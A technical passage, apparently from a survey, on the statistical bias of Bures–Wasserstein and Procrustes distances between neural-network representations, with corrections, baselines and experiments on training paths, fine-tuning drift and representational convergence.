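The excess depends on the eigenvalues, so it can differ between models and affect their rankings. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, built an example in 2,048 dimensions using rectified Gaussians, which are Gaussian vectors with every negative entry set to zero. They measured the squared distance, including the difference in means, from each of two such distributions to a third whose mean and covariance they knew exactly.

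| | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1123.0 | 1114.8 |
| Estimate from 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 |
| Estimate from 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 |

The second distribution is closer to the reference, but with 50,000 samples the estimates put the first one closer in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the estimates gave the correct order every time.

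The standard deviations at 50,000 samples were only 0.2 and 0.5, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the mistake. Chen and colleagues explain why for Gaussian data. If no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the worst-case bias of the plug-in estimate scales as N²/n, where N is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. Its standard deviation scales only as √(N/n) once n exceeds N. Error bars from repeated sampling therefore reveal little about the bias, which is the main source of error.

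The first distribution has variance 0.34 in every direction and the reference has 0.75, so every eigenvalue of the Bures matrix is √(0.34 × 0.75), or about 0.51. The rule of thumb then predicts an excess of 10.6 at 50,000 samples, close to the observed 10.7, even though the data are not Gaussian. Heavier tails would make the sample variances noisier and increase the excess.

### Correcting the excess

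The traces in the distance formula are easy to estimate without bias, but the estimated cross term is too small on average when the samples are independent. Tiomoko and Couillet correct this bias using random matrix theory, which describes how the eigenvalues of large sample covariances spread out around the true ones. Their method estimates the true cross term from the observed eigenvalues.

When both samples contain n inputs, the correction has a simple form. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the product of the two sample covariances. The plug-in cross term is the sum of their square roots. Now put the λs on the diagonal of a matrix, subtract (1/n)vvᵀ, where v is the column of their square roots, and call the eigenvalues of the result ξ₁, ξ₂, …. The corrected cross term is

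2n × the sum of (√λⱼ − √ξⱼ).

Each ξⱼ is just below λⱼ, so the differences are tiny, and multiplying them by 2n gives the right scale. If the two sample sizes differ, the estimate also needs a numerical integral. In 512 dimensions, the corrected estimate was 0.0245, and the true value was 0.0241.

The correction requires more inputs than units in both samples. It also assumes that the inputs are independent and that the true eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds above zero. The eigenvalue assumption is doubtful for layers whose activations barely vary in many directions. Unlike the plug-in estimate, the corrected squared distance can be negative, especially when the true distance is small.

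A simpler method is to extrapolate from two sample sizes, one twice the other. The leading part of the excess is proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number of inputs halves it. Subtracting the smaller sample's estimate from twice the larger sample's estimate cancels that part. Applied to the averages in Bińkowski and colleagues' example, this gives 1122.3 and 1116.6, which restores the correct order. Chen and colleagues show that the remaining bias is of order N³/n² in the worst case, so extrapolation helps only when n is well above N.

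They also propose a method that needs only about N/ε² samples for an error of ε in the squared distance, which they prove is the best possible rate. It starts with a rough covariance from a small pilot sample, expands the distance in powers of the remaining error, and estimates each power from separate batches of data. It never multiplies a sample by itself, which removes the main source of bias.

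No method can remove the bias for every distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues prove this using mixtures of two Gaussians. The average of any estimator based on n samples is a polynomial in the mixing proportion, but the true squared distance is not, because it contains a standard deviation, a square root that does not simplify to a polynomial.

Corrections for independent samples also fail when both models process the same inputs. *Random matrix theory improved Fréchet mean of symmetric positive definite matrices* (2024) gives this as the main limitation of such estimators. But for two checkpoints of one run, sharing inputs is usually better than correcting the distance afterwards. Checkpoints that respond similarly have similar sampling errors, which mostly cancel in Δ₁ − Δ₂. In the Gaussian calculation above, if each unit's responses have correlation r between the checkpoints, and different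 units are uncorrelated, the excess is multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 therefore removes about 81% of the excess, and a correlation of 0.99 removes 98%.

### Shared inputs: Procrustes distances are too small

The Procrustes distance, which equals the Bures–Wasserstein distance between Gram matrices, has the opposite error. It uses the rotation that best aligns the two networks on the sampled inputs. With many units and few inputs, the rotation can fit chance correlations that would disappear on new inputs, which makes the networks look more similar than they are. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) studied how large this error can be in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*.

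Their worst example has two unrelated networks whose N units each respond with 1 or −1 at random. The true cross-covariance C is zero, so the squared distance per unit is 2, its largest possible value. In a sample of M inputs, however, each entry of C is an average of M random signs, with a standard deviation of 1/√M. The singular values of such a matrix add up to about 0.85 × N√(N/M) when both N and M are large and M is much larger than N. The estimated squared distance per unit is therefore too small by about

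1.7 × √(N/M),

and the normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is about 0.85 × √(N/M) instead of 0. For 4,096 units and 50,000 inputs, two unrelated networks get a similarity of 0.24. Halving that takes 200,000 inputs, because the error falls with the square root of M.

The slow rate comes from singular values whose true value is zero. Noise can only increase these, whereas it can increase or decrease large ones. The error is therefore largest for networks with little in common.

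Pospisil and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error per unit for any networks with bounded responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit scales as N/√M. Under both the limit and the example, halving the error takes four times as many inputs. If the number of units doubles, however, keeping the error the same takes four times as many inputs under the limit but only twice as many in the example. The limit is of little practical use for wide layers. At 4,096 units and 50,000 inputs, N/√M is already 18, while the squared distance per unit between layers of unit variance cannot exceed 2.

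#### An estimator based on moments

To reduce the error, Pospisil and colleagues approximate the sum of the singular values of C. These are the square roots of the eigenvalues of CCᵀ, and replacing the square root with a polynomial lets them compute the sum from the traces of CCᵀ, (CCᵀ)², and so on, which have unbiased estimates. To estimate the first trace, we multiply the inner product of two different inputs' responses in one network by the inner product of their responses in the other, then average over all such pairs. The plug-in calculation also pairs each input with itself, and those products are never negative, which pushes the estimate up.

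Higher powers make the polynomial more accurate but are much noisier to estimate. The method therefore uses the coefficients that minimise the worst-case squared bias plus the variance. The researcher can also cap the bias, though a tighter cap makes the estimate noisier. The method also gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, which missed the true value in only 2.3% of simulations.

They tested the new estimate on two versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 100 randomly chosen units from the second-to-last layer of each. They treated the similarity computed from 432,064 images as the true value. With few images, the plug-in similarity was up to three times too high, and it improved slowly as more were added. The new estimate was close on average but varied more. The size of the plug-in bias also depended on the units chosen. Across 1,000 random sets, its correlation with the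 effective number of dimensions was −0.31, so an apparent difference in similarity between layers could partly reflect a difference in dimension.

In recordings from mouse visual cortex where the true similarity was 1, the plug-in estimate was more accurate than the moment-based estimate, whose confidence intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The moment-based estimate seems most useful for checking whether a low or moderate similarity is real.

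### Fewer inputs than units

When there are fewer inputs than units, both errors can become extreme. For a layer of 4,096 units with equal variances and no correlations, two independent samples of 1,000 inputs give a squared feature distance of about 1.2 per unit, although the true value is 0 and the maximum is 2. The samples occupy different 1,000-dimensional subspaces, so much of the variance in one has no counterpart in the other. The rule of thumb gives 2.05, which is above the maximum, because it only works when the errors are small.

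Two unrelated layers of this kind, compared on the same 1,000 inputs, would have an estimated NBS of about 0.94, although the true value is 0. In such wide layers, the responses to different inputs are almost perpendicular, so both Gram matrices are close to a multiple of the identity and the rule of thumb applies again with units and inputs exchanged. Real layers usually have fewer effective dimensions, so their errors should be smaller, but a high similarity from 1,000 inputs is weak evidence on its own.

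Pereira, Mestre and Gregoratti (2023), in *Asymptotics of Distances Between Sample Covariance Matrices*, note that with fewer samples than dimensions there are generally no estimators that converge to the true distance. They instead study how distances between the sample covariances behave, so that researchers can predict how well those distances will separate groups of data. Their theory covers distances built from functions of each matrix separately, including the Frobenius distance between A^½ and B^½. It does not cover the Bures–Wasserstein distance, which is never larger than that Frobenius distance.

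Shrinkage is a common remedy for poor covariance estimates. The simplest version replaces a sample covariance S with (1 − α)S + αtI, where t is the average variance and α is between 0 and 1. This pulls the eigenvalues towards their average and adds variance in directions where the sample has none. *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators* (2024) derives another shrinkage estimator from the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance.

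Shrinkage can improve the estimate of each covariance without improving the estimate of the distance between them. For two covariances near the identity, simple shrinkage with weight α multiplies both the sampling excess and the real squared distance by about (1 − α)². With very few inputs, it also gives both matrices the same variance in most directions, which makes the models look alike. Using the same α for every model is safer, because different values can create a difference where none exists.

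### Tokens from the same text

Language models produce one activation vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so 100 texts of 1,000 tokens give 100,000 vectors. These vectors are not independent, because tokens in one text share a topic, a style and much of their context. Tiomoko and Couillet, Pospisil and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all assume independent samples.

Suppose, in the Gaussian calculation, that each text has m tokens and any two tokens in a text have correlation r in every direction after whitening. The excess then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r². With 1,000 tokens per text and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is about 11, so the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 9,000 independent ones. Real correlations vary with direction and with the distance between tokens, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that sampling a few tokens from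 each of many texts gives a better estimate than sampling many tokens from a few texts.

### Baselines

To get a baseline for the sampling error without a formula, we can split the inputs at random into two halves, run the same model on both, and measure the distance between the two feature covariances. The true distance is 0, so whatever we measure is sampling error. Bińkowski and colleagues ran a similar check on the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 10,000 images, the squared distance between the two sets of features, which included the difference in means, was still about 8.1, although it should have been close to 0.

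Each half has only half the inputs, so a split-half baseline has about twice the excess of a comparison between two full independent samples. The easiest solution is to use halves throughout. Let A₁ and A₂ be the covariances of model A on the two halves, and B₁ and B₂ those of model B. Then

d²(A₁, B₂) − ½ (d²(A₁, A₂) + d²(B₁, B₂))

removes most of the excess if the two models have similar covariances. For language models, all tokens from one text must go into the same half. Otherwise the halves share some of their sampling error, and the baseline is too low.

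Procrustes distances and NBS need a baseline for networks that have nothing in common. Shuffling one network's inputs before the comparison provides this baseline, because it breaks the link between the two sets of responses but leaves both feature covariances unchanged. Pospisil and colleagues made a similar baseline from the mouse recordings by comparing separate groups of 40 neurons that had responded to different images. The true similarity was 0, but the plug-in estimate was clearly higher. For an example of high similarity, they compared the same neurons' responses to the same images on two occasions.

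### A practical procedure

1. Choose the inputs. For two checkpoints of one run, use the same inputs for both. For text, take a few tokens from each of many documents.
2. Estimate the excess in advance. For feature covariances from independent samples, use the general version of the rule with eigenvalues from a pilot run, or the simple rule for a cautious figure. For Procrustes comparisons, use 0.85 × √(N/M) as a rough guide to the similarity that unrelated layers would show.
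3. If the expected error is larger than the difference of interest, collect more inputs. If that is impossible, compare only the variances of individual units, or project both models onto the same small set of directions, chosen using other data.
4. Compute a baseline with the same number of inputs as the main comparison: split halves for feature covariances, shuffled inputs for Procrustes distances and NBS.
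5. Repeat the comparison with half the inputs. If the result changes noticeably, the sample is too small to trust the plug-in value.
6. Apply a correction if the error is still too large. For independent samples with more inputs than units, use Tiomoko and Couillet's formula or extrapolation. For a low Procrustes similarity, use the moment-based estimator. Extrapolation in 1/M is unsuitable there, because the error falls more slowly than 1/M.
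7. Use the same number of inputs for every pair of models in a ranking, and report that number and the baseline with each distance. For error bars, resample whole documents instead of individual tokens.

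## Experiments on trained networks

### One network's path through training

Two networks may end training equally far from their starting points even if one changes steadily and the other reorganises its responses several times. To distinguish such cases, Krishnagopal recorded a hidden layer's feature covariance on the same held-out inputs at many checkpoints, divided each covariance by its trace, and added up the Bures–Wasserstein distances between successive checkpoints. Krishnagopal defines tortuosity as this path length divided by the distance between the first and last checkpoints. By the triangle inequality, it is at least 1, and higher values mean less direct paths.

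The main experiments tested whether a network takes a less direct path when its task combines more parts of the input. Each input was a list of ten independent Gaussian numbers, and a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units had to report the signs of the first k numbers. The mean ratio over ten random seeds rose with k, from 1.26 for k = 1 to 1.61 for k = 2, 1.84 for k = 3 and 2.05 for k = 4.

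The number of classes doubles each time k increases by one, which alone could explain the rise. Krishnagopal therefore ran a second version in which the network only classified whether the number of positive values among the first k inputs was odd or even. This task always has two classes, but a network cannot beat chance without using all k inputs.

| k | Updates to reach 75% accuracy | Ratio at 75% accuracy | Ratio after 300 updates | Path length after 300 updates | Start-to-finish distance after 300 updates |
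|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 2.88 | 3.05 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 1.87 | 3.15 | 3.24 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 175.3 | 4.18 | 5.14 | 4.59 | 0.89 |

Stopping every network at the same accuracy means that they train for different numbers of updates. The easiest task took only about two, which gave the path almost no chance to change direction. Giving every network 300 updates solves this problem but lets their accuracies differ. The ratio rises with k either way, so neither problem seems to explain the whole effect. After 300 updates, the path for k = 4 is almost three times as long as for k = 1, although the k = 4 network ends up closer to where it started.

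The pattern had already appeared after 20 updates, when the ratio was 1.18 for k = 1 and 1.97 for k = 4. At that point the networks on the hardest task were still far from 75% accuracy. The ratio may therefore reflect how hard it is to find a solution as much as the structure of that solution.

Krishnagopal found the same trend in small convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition. On dSprites, a set of simple rendered shapes, the ratio was 3.0 when the answer depended on one visual property, 4.9 with two and 7.1 with three. In another task, each input was three photographs side by side, and the network had to determine whether an odd or even number of the first k showed animals. The mean ratio was 1.5 for k = 1, 4.4 for k = 2 and 8.1 for k = 3, but this test had only five seeds, and their ratios at k = 3 ranged from 4.4 to 13.9.

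The ratio also depends on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint, because widely spaced checkpoints miss small detours. Keeping only every twentieth checkpoint in the sign-reporting task lowered the ratios to between 1.09 and 1.71 but did not change their order. Ratios from studies with different checkpoint intervals are therefore not comparable.

The Bures–Wasserstein distance may not have been essential. When Krishnagopal recomputed the paths with the Frobenius distance and with a distance based on CKA, the average ratio still rose with k. Bures–Wasserstein had at most a small advantage in ordering the tasks: all four came out in the expected order in all ten seeds, compared with nine for CKA and eight for Frobenius.

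#### Which inputs move the covariance

Krishnagopal also used the distance to find which parts of the input a layer responds to. The method very slightly rescales one input number in every example and measures how far the layer's covariance moves. In this test, each input had eight numbers, and the correct label depended on the signs of two of them. Before training, those two accounted for 22% of the layer's total sensitivity, close to the 25% expected if all eight counted equally. After training, they accounted for 93%. A simpler measure, based on how much the raw activations changed, gave 84%.

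The sensitivity also depended on the task when the images stayed the same. Krishnagopal trained separate networks to classify dSprites shapes by size, horizontal position or vertical position. The property a network learned to classify accounted for 100% of its sensitivity for size, 72% for horizontal position and 73% for vertical position.

#### Predicting later drift

A further 120 runs tested whether the path predicts how far a network will drift with more training. Krishnagopal trained 30 networks on each of the four sign-reporting tasks for 180 epochs (passes through the training data), computed the ratio, and then trained them for another 30 epochs. Among networks with the same task, those that had taken less direct paths drifted further during the extra training. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.87 standard deviations more drift (p < 0.001). The start-to-finish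 distance had no detectable relationship with later drift (p = 0.89).

Persistent fluctuations may explain some of this. If a network's covariance is still fluctuating at epoch 180, the fluctuations make its path longer but barely change the start-to-finish distance, and they will probably continue for the next 30 epochs. Computing the ratio from the early epochs alone would be a harder test.

A second result is harder to explain this way. Krishnagopal added random changes to each network's weights, 2% as large as the weights, and measured how far the covariance moved. It moved farther in networks with less direct paths, by 0.51 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the ratio. Again, the start-to-finish distance did not significantly predict the movement (p = 0.33).

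#### An optimiser that takes a more direct path

If the distance can describe a path, an optimiser can also use it to choose one. Let Δ be a small change in the network's parameters. The squared distance that the covariance moves is approximately ¼ΔᵀGΔ, where the matrix G records how strongly each combination of parameters affects the covariance. Krishnagopal's optimiser uses the update

Δ = −γ (G + λI)⁻¹ g,

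where g is the gradient of the loss, γ is the learning rate and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Dividing by G shrinks the update in directions that would move the covariance a long way. Among all updates with the same predicted movement (plus a small penalty from λ), this one reduces the loss fastest to first order.

Krishnagopal compared the new optimiser with three others on a four-class task, using 30 seeds and stopping each run at 72% validation accuracy. The ratio of path length to start-to-finish distance was 2.66 for Adam, the most widely used of the four, and 29% lower for the new optimiser, at 1.90. The path was 38% shorter, at 1.21 instead of 1.95, but the ratio fell by less because the start-to-finish distance also shrank.

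The new optimiser's shorter path did not make training faster. It needed about 66 steps to reach the target, while Adam needed 47, and their test accuracies were almost the same. The new optimiser was also not clearly better than natural gradient descent, an established method that limits changes in the network's outputs instead of its covariance. Natural gradient descent had a ratio of 1.99, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). But when Krishnagopal gave both methods 120 updates with the same maximum step size, the ratio was 2.51 for the new optimiser and 3.52 for natural gradient descent.

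The networks in this comparison were tiny, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the optimisers could adjust only 24 random combinations of the parameters. With 36 and 48 combinations, the advantage over Adam fell to 19% and 17%. This trend is not especially encouraging for networks with billions of parameters, for which G would also take a lot of computation to estimate.

### Limiting drift during fine-tuning

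*AEGIS* describes an attempt to use the distance on a much larger model, PaliGemma 2, which has about 3 billion parameters and answers questions about images. Fine-tuning it to control a robot arm quickly damages that ability, because the robot task produces large gradients throughout the model.

Before fine-tuning, AEGIS runs the original model on 3,000 questions about images and records the mean and variance of every unit in each of its 26 language layers. At each step of fine-tuning, it computes the same statistics from the current batch of robot data. The penalty for a layer of N units is

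(1/N) × the sum over units of (μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)²,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are a unit's original mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are the current ones. This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with diagonal covariances, divided by N.

Instead of adding the penalty to the loss, AEGIS computes two gradients for each layer, one for the robot task and one for the penalty. The two conflict if following the task gradient would increase the penalty, in which case AEGIS removes the part of the task gradient responsible and keeps the rest. About half the layers had a conflict at any given step, but removing the conflicting part reduced the gradient's squared length by only 0.62% on average.

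The experiment ran for 1,500 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's loss on held-out image questions from 0.39 to 0.78. Low-rank adaptation, which restricts the weight changes to a small number of directions, raised it to 0.51. With AEGIS, the loss stayed roughly flat. Accuracy on a separate set of 5,000 questions was 60.2% for the original model, 57.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 59.3% with low-rank adaptation and 60.2% with AEGIS. The robot-control loss fell about as fast with AEGIS as in ordinary fine-tuning, but training took roughly 40% longer.

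These results are encouraging, but they are only limited evidence about the Wasserstein distance itself. None of the conditions replaced it with another penalty, such as the squared difference between variances, so the benefit may come mainly from removing conflicting gradients. The error bars come from resampling the test questions and do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The experiment also measured only the loss on recorded robot movements, not whether the arm would complete more tasks.

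Another problem is that the two sets of statistics come from different data. The original statistics describe responses to image questions, and the current ones describe responses to robot camera views and instructions, so the penalty would probably be well above zero before fine-tuning changed any weights. The penalty therefore encourages the model to process robot scenes with activations like those it used for ordinary photographs, which is not quite the same as keeping its responses to photographs unchanged.

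Ignoring correlations is another compromise, since the penalty does not directly constrain the roughly 2.1 million covariances between a layer's 2,048 units. The preserved accuracy suggests that this did little harm here, though it might do more in a longer run.

### Networks trained on different data

Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies usually share coordinates. It is less obvious whether two networks share them when they start from identical random weights but learn from slightly different data. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) studies this case using data augmentation, which alters training images (by rotating or cropping them, for example) so that the network learns to handle such changes.

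He and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10's small photographs. In the first experiment, the copies shared a random seed and differed only in the amount of noise added to their training images. The researchers then showed every network the same 10,000 unaltered test images and compared the responses using the angle whose cosine is the normalised Bures similarity (NBS). This measure depends on the Gram matrices, so the study does not test distances between feature covariances.

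When each network's responses were rotated onto another's, as is usual, the networks formed an orderly sequence from least to most noise. When the noise covered only a square patch of each image, they formed a two-dimensional surface, with patch size varying along one direction and noise strength along the other. After alignment, a linear model could also predict Gaussian noise strength and patch size for held-out networks. Without the rotation, the orderly arrangement disappeared.

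The unrotated comparison may have failed because sharing a random seed is not enough to give two networks the same coordinates, but the way the layers were reduced could also explain it. He and colleagues reduced any layer with more than 1,000 activations to its 1,000 strongest principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its responses vary most. If they did this separately for each network and kept the results in component coordinates, the reduction alone would have given each network its own axes, with arbitrary signs, and the comparison would have failed even if the original units still matched. They do not specify how they handled the components, so the experiment is weaker evidence about shared coordinates than it first appears.

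#### Augmentation and random seeds

Another experiment compared the effect of augmentation with that of changing the random seed. For both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, He and colleagues calculated the average distance between networks with the same seed, trained with and without augmentation, and the average distance between networks with different seeds and the same augmentation.

Adding weak noise to the training images changed the representation about as much as retraining from a new seed. Augmentation had the larger effect once the noise strength reached around 0.2. The distance between seeds is a useful baseline, because a distance between two training methods is hard to interpret if a new seed would have produced one just as large. The baseline is rough, however, because it comes from only three seeds.

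#### Combining networks

Increasing one type of augmentation moves the representation along a path away from the network trained without it. The distance also gives the angle between the paths for two types where they leave that network. For eight types of augmentation, the average angles were between about 60 and 81 degrees. In a space with around a million dimensions, two random directions are almost always very close to 90 degrees apart, so the paths partly shared a direction.

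He and colleagues then combined networks trained with two types of augmentation by averaging their predicted probabilities. The larger the angle between the two types, the more the combination tended to improve on the average accuracy of its members, probably because networks that represent images differently make different mistakes. However, eight types give only 28 pairs, and each type appears in seven of them, so the correlation is weaker evidence than 28 independent comparisons would be.

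The rotation matches up responses to individual images, so it can also show which images' responses changed most. In an early layer, occasionally turning training images grey most affected the responses to test images with bright backgrounds and diagonal edges. In the last hidden layer, He and colleagues saw no obvious pattern.

### How the measures perform in a benchmark

None of these studies establishes whether a Procrustes distance is better than the alternatives. Testing that requires pairs of networks whose true similarity is known, at least in relative terms. In early work with NBS, Tang and colleagues (2020) checked whether similarity scores could separate models trained on different data. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering graphs, language and images.

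The benchmark has six tests. Two check whether networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three use groups of networks trained with different amounts of label scrambling, misleading shortcuts or augmentation, and check whether networks in the same group score as more similar than networks in different groups. The last checks whether nearby layers of a network score as more similar than distant ones.

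No measure did well in all three domains (language, images and graphs), but Procrustes distance on responses scaled to the same overall size ranked in the top half of the measures in each. CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which compares only the lists of each input's nearest neighbours.

The table gives results for BERT, a language model, on film-review sentences and for ResNet-18 on photographs. The accuracy, output and layer-order tests use rank correlations, and the others use a score with a maximum of 1.

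| Test | BERT, scaled Procrustes | BERT, unscaled Procrustes | BERT, CKA | ResNet-18, scaled Procrustes | ResNet-18, unscaled Procrustes | ResNet-18, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Outputs | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
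| Augmentation | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

For BERT, the unscaled distance was much better than the scaled one at recognising networks trained on scrambled labels. This suggests that memorising random labels changes the overall size of the responses, a difference that scaling removes. For ResNet-18, scaling usually helped a little.

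The benchmark also includes the angle whose cosine is NBS. In these tests, the angle gives exactly the same results as the scaled Procrustes distance, because the tests use only the order in which a measure ranks pairs of networks. Both measures depend only on NBS, and they always rank the pairs in the same order.

None of the 24 measures compares feature covariances. Comparing them would make no sense for many of the networks, which were trained separately and so don't share coordinates. But the benchmark also contains copies of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Those copies should share coordinates, so researchers could run the same tests on their feature covariances. None of the studies described here reports this or any other direct test of the full feature-covariance distance on a language model. AEGIS comes closest,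 but it uses only variances, and it uses the distance as a training signal without checking how well it measures similarity.

### Whether larger models are becoming more alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the evidence for this results from how researchers calculate similarity scores.

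Capable models tend to be wider and have more layers, and both can inflate similarity scores. When the number of inputs is limited, extra width raises Procrustes similarity and CKA even between unrelated networks. Extra layers matter because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With 24 layers in one model and 32 in the other, they are picking the highest of 768 scores, so a deeper model is more likely to get a high score by chance.

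To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs and repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this a few hundred times shows what scores chance can produce. If t is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, a raw score s becomes

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.5.

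Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions, and calculated the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 before the correction to 0.39 after it. For CKA, it fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that counts how many nearest neighbours two models share, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs they treat as close neighbours, but that the evidence that their overall geometry is converging mostly disappears.

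Even after the correction, all 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance would explain, by both CKA and the neighbour measure. The disputed claim is that similarity rises with capability.

The Procrustes result is also less certain than the others. Each shuffle requires a new singular value decomposition, so Gröger and colleagues tested Procrustes on only 12 language models and four vision models. A correlation of 0.39 in so few models could reflect a weak real trend or none. The correction may also weaken real trends by adding noise. The widest models had eight units per input, which brings chance similarity close to 1. If the threshold is 0.98, an error of 0.002 in the raw score becomes an error of 0.1 in the corrected one.

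### The choice of inputs

All these scores depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026), a study of speech models, found that the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. The study used vowels because phoneticians know how they are arranged acoustically. Two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane, and researchers can measure them from a recording without using any of the models under test. A representation scores highly if the distances between its vowels have the same order as the distances on that plane.

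Khaous and Wisniewski scored 27 representations in 15 languages. The median score was 0.90 for models pretrained on speech or other audio, 0.85 for simple spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for networks with random weights. They asked how much the pretrained models' advantage over the spectral features depended on decisions that papers rarely report.

English recordings, which had 28 vowel categories, allowed the most detailed test. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew random sets of categories and measured the advantage on each. The advantage differed by 0.146 on average between two sets of five categories, although the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Two researchers could easily disagree about which kind of representation was better just because they had picked different vowels. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the average advantage by only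 0.005.

Other routine choices had smaller but noticeable effects. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised every representation's score, but by 0.12 for the six weakest and only 0.03 for the six strongest, which made the models look more alike. Reporting each model's score at its best layer accounted for 46% of the typical advantage over the spectral features, for much the same reason that deeper models score higher in the comparison of language and vision models.

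The paper's title is a stronger claim than its ranking results support. The table shows how well two rankings of the 16 trained and spectral representations agreed for English, where a value of 1 means the same order.

| Change | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|
| Different random sets of 20 categories | 0.92 |
| Different random sets of 14 categories | 0.84 |
| Procrustes instead of the usual score | 0.64 |
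| Different random sets of 5 categories | 0.31 |

With 14 or more categories, switching to Procrustes changed the ranking more than switching the vowels did. The choice of vowels mattered more only with very small sets. The comparison is also biased in favor of larger sets, because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 categories must share at least 12, while two sets of five share fewer than one on average. Two large sets with little overlap might disagree considerably more.

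## How far real activations are from Gaussian

Researchers often describe activations as approximately Gaussian, but they can mean three things. Some mean the distribution of a single unit's responses to many inputs, which is one column of the activation matrix X. Others mean the distribution of the entries in a single activation vector, which is one row of X. A few mean the joint distribution of the layer's responses, which involves all the rows together.

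Only the joint distribution is directly relevant to whether the Bures–Wasserstein distance equals the Wasserstein distance between two sets of activations. Most of the published evidence concerns columns and rows, because they are much easier to measure.

### What columns and rows can rule out

If a layer's activations are jointly Gaussian, every unit is Gaussian, and so is every weighted sum of units. One clearly non-Gaussian unit is therefore enough to rule out a jointly Gaussian layer. However, units can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, suppose unit 1 follows a standard Gaussian and unit 2 equals unit 1 multiplied by a random sign. Both units are Gaussian and they are uncorrelated, but every pair of activations lies on one of two diagonal lines.

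The entries within a row are weaker evidence of whether a layer's activations are Gaussian. If a network gave the same vector for every input, that vector's entries might follow a normal distribution, but the cloud of activations would be a single point. A jointly Gaussian layer can also have heavy-tailed rows. If 1% of its units have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1, the entries of a typical row have an excess kurtosis of about 73, because a few units produce much larger values than the others. Heavy-tailed rows therefore rule out only a Gaussian layer whose units have equal means and variances and little correlation.

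Rotating the layer also changes how the entries in each row and column are distributed. After a random rotation, each entry is a weighted sum of all the old entries, so the entries of almost any vector look Gaussian. The cloud of activations keeps its shape and changes only its orientation.

### Measurements of language models

In language models, the vectors that enter a block seem to be closer to Gaussian than the values computed inside it. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, plotted histograms for Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The hidden states had one peak and roughly followed a Gaussian curve, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. This agreed with earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who had found roughly Gaussian values before the attention and MLP blocks and roughly Laplacian values inside them. (An MLP block expands the vector, applies a nonlinearity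 and projects the result back. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and an excess kurtosis of 3.)

Devoto and colleagues did not formally test the Gaussian approximation. They used it to predict how much attention future tokens will give each stored token, so that the model can discard the least useful ones. Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 on a test with 4,000-token contexts after discarding half the stored tokens, compared with 95.3 when it kept them all. The prediction for each stored token depends on a single weighted sum of a future vector's entries, so this result supports the Gaussian approximation for such sums but not for the joint distribution.

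Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, measured the rows of a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), taking single vectors at two positions in each of eight texts. The table gives the median excess kurtosis of the entries in the first block.

| Values | At initialisation | After 4,500 training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP, before the nonlinearity | 0.03 | 54.8 |
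| Inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity | 3.09 | 138.1 |
| MLP output, added to the residual stream | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.01 | −0.12 |

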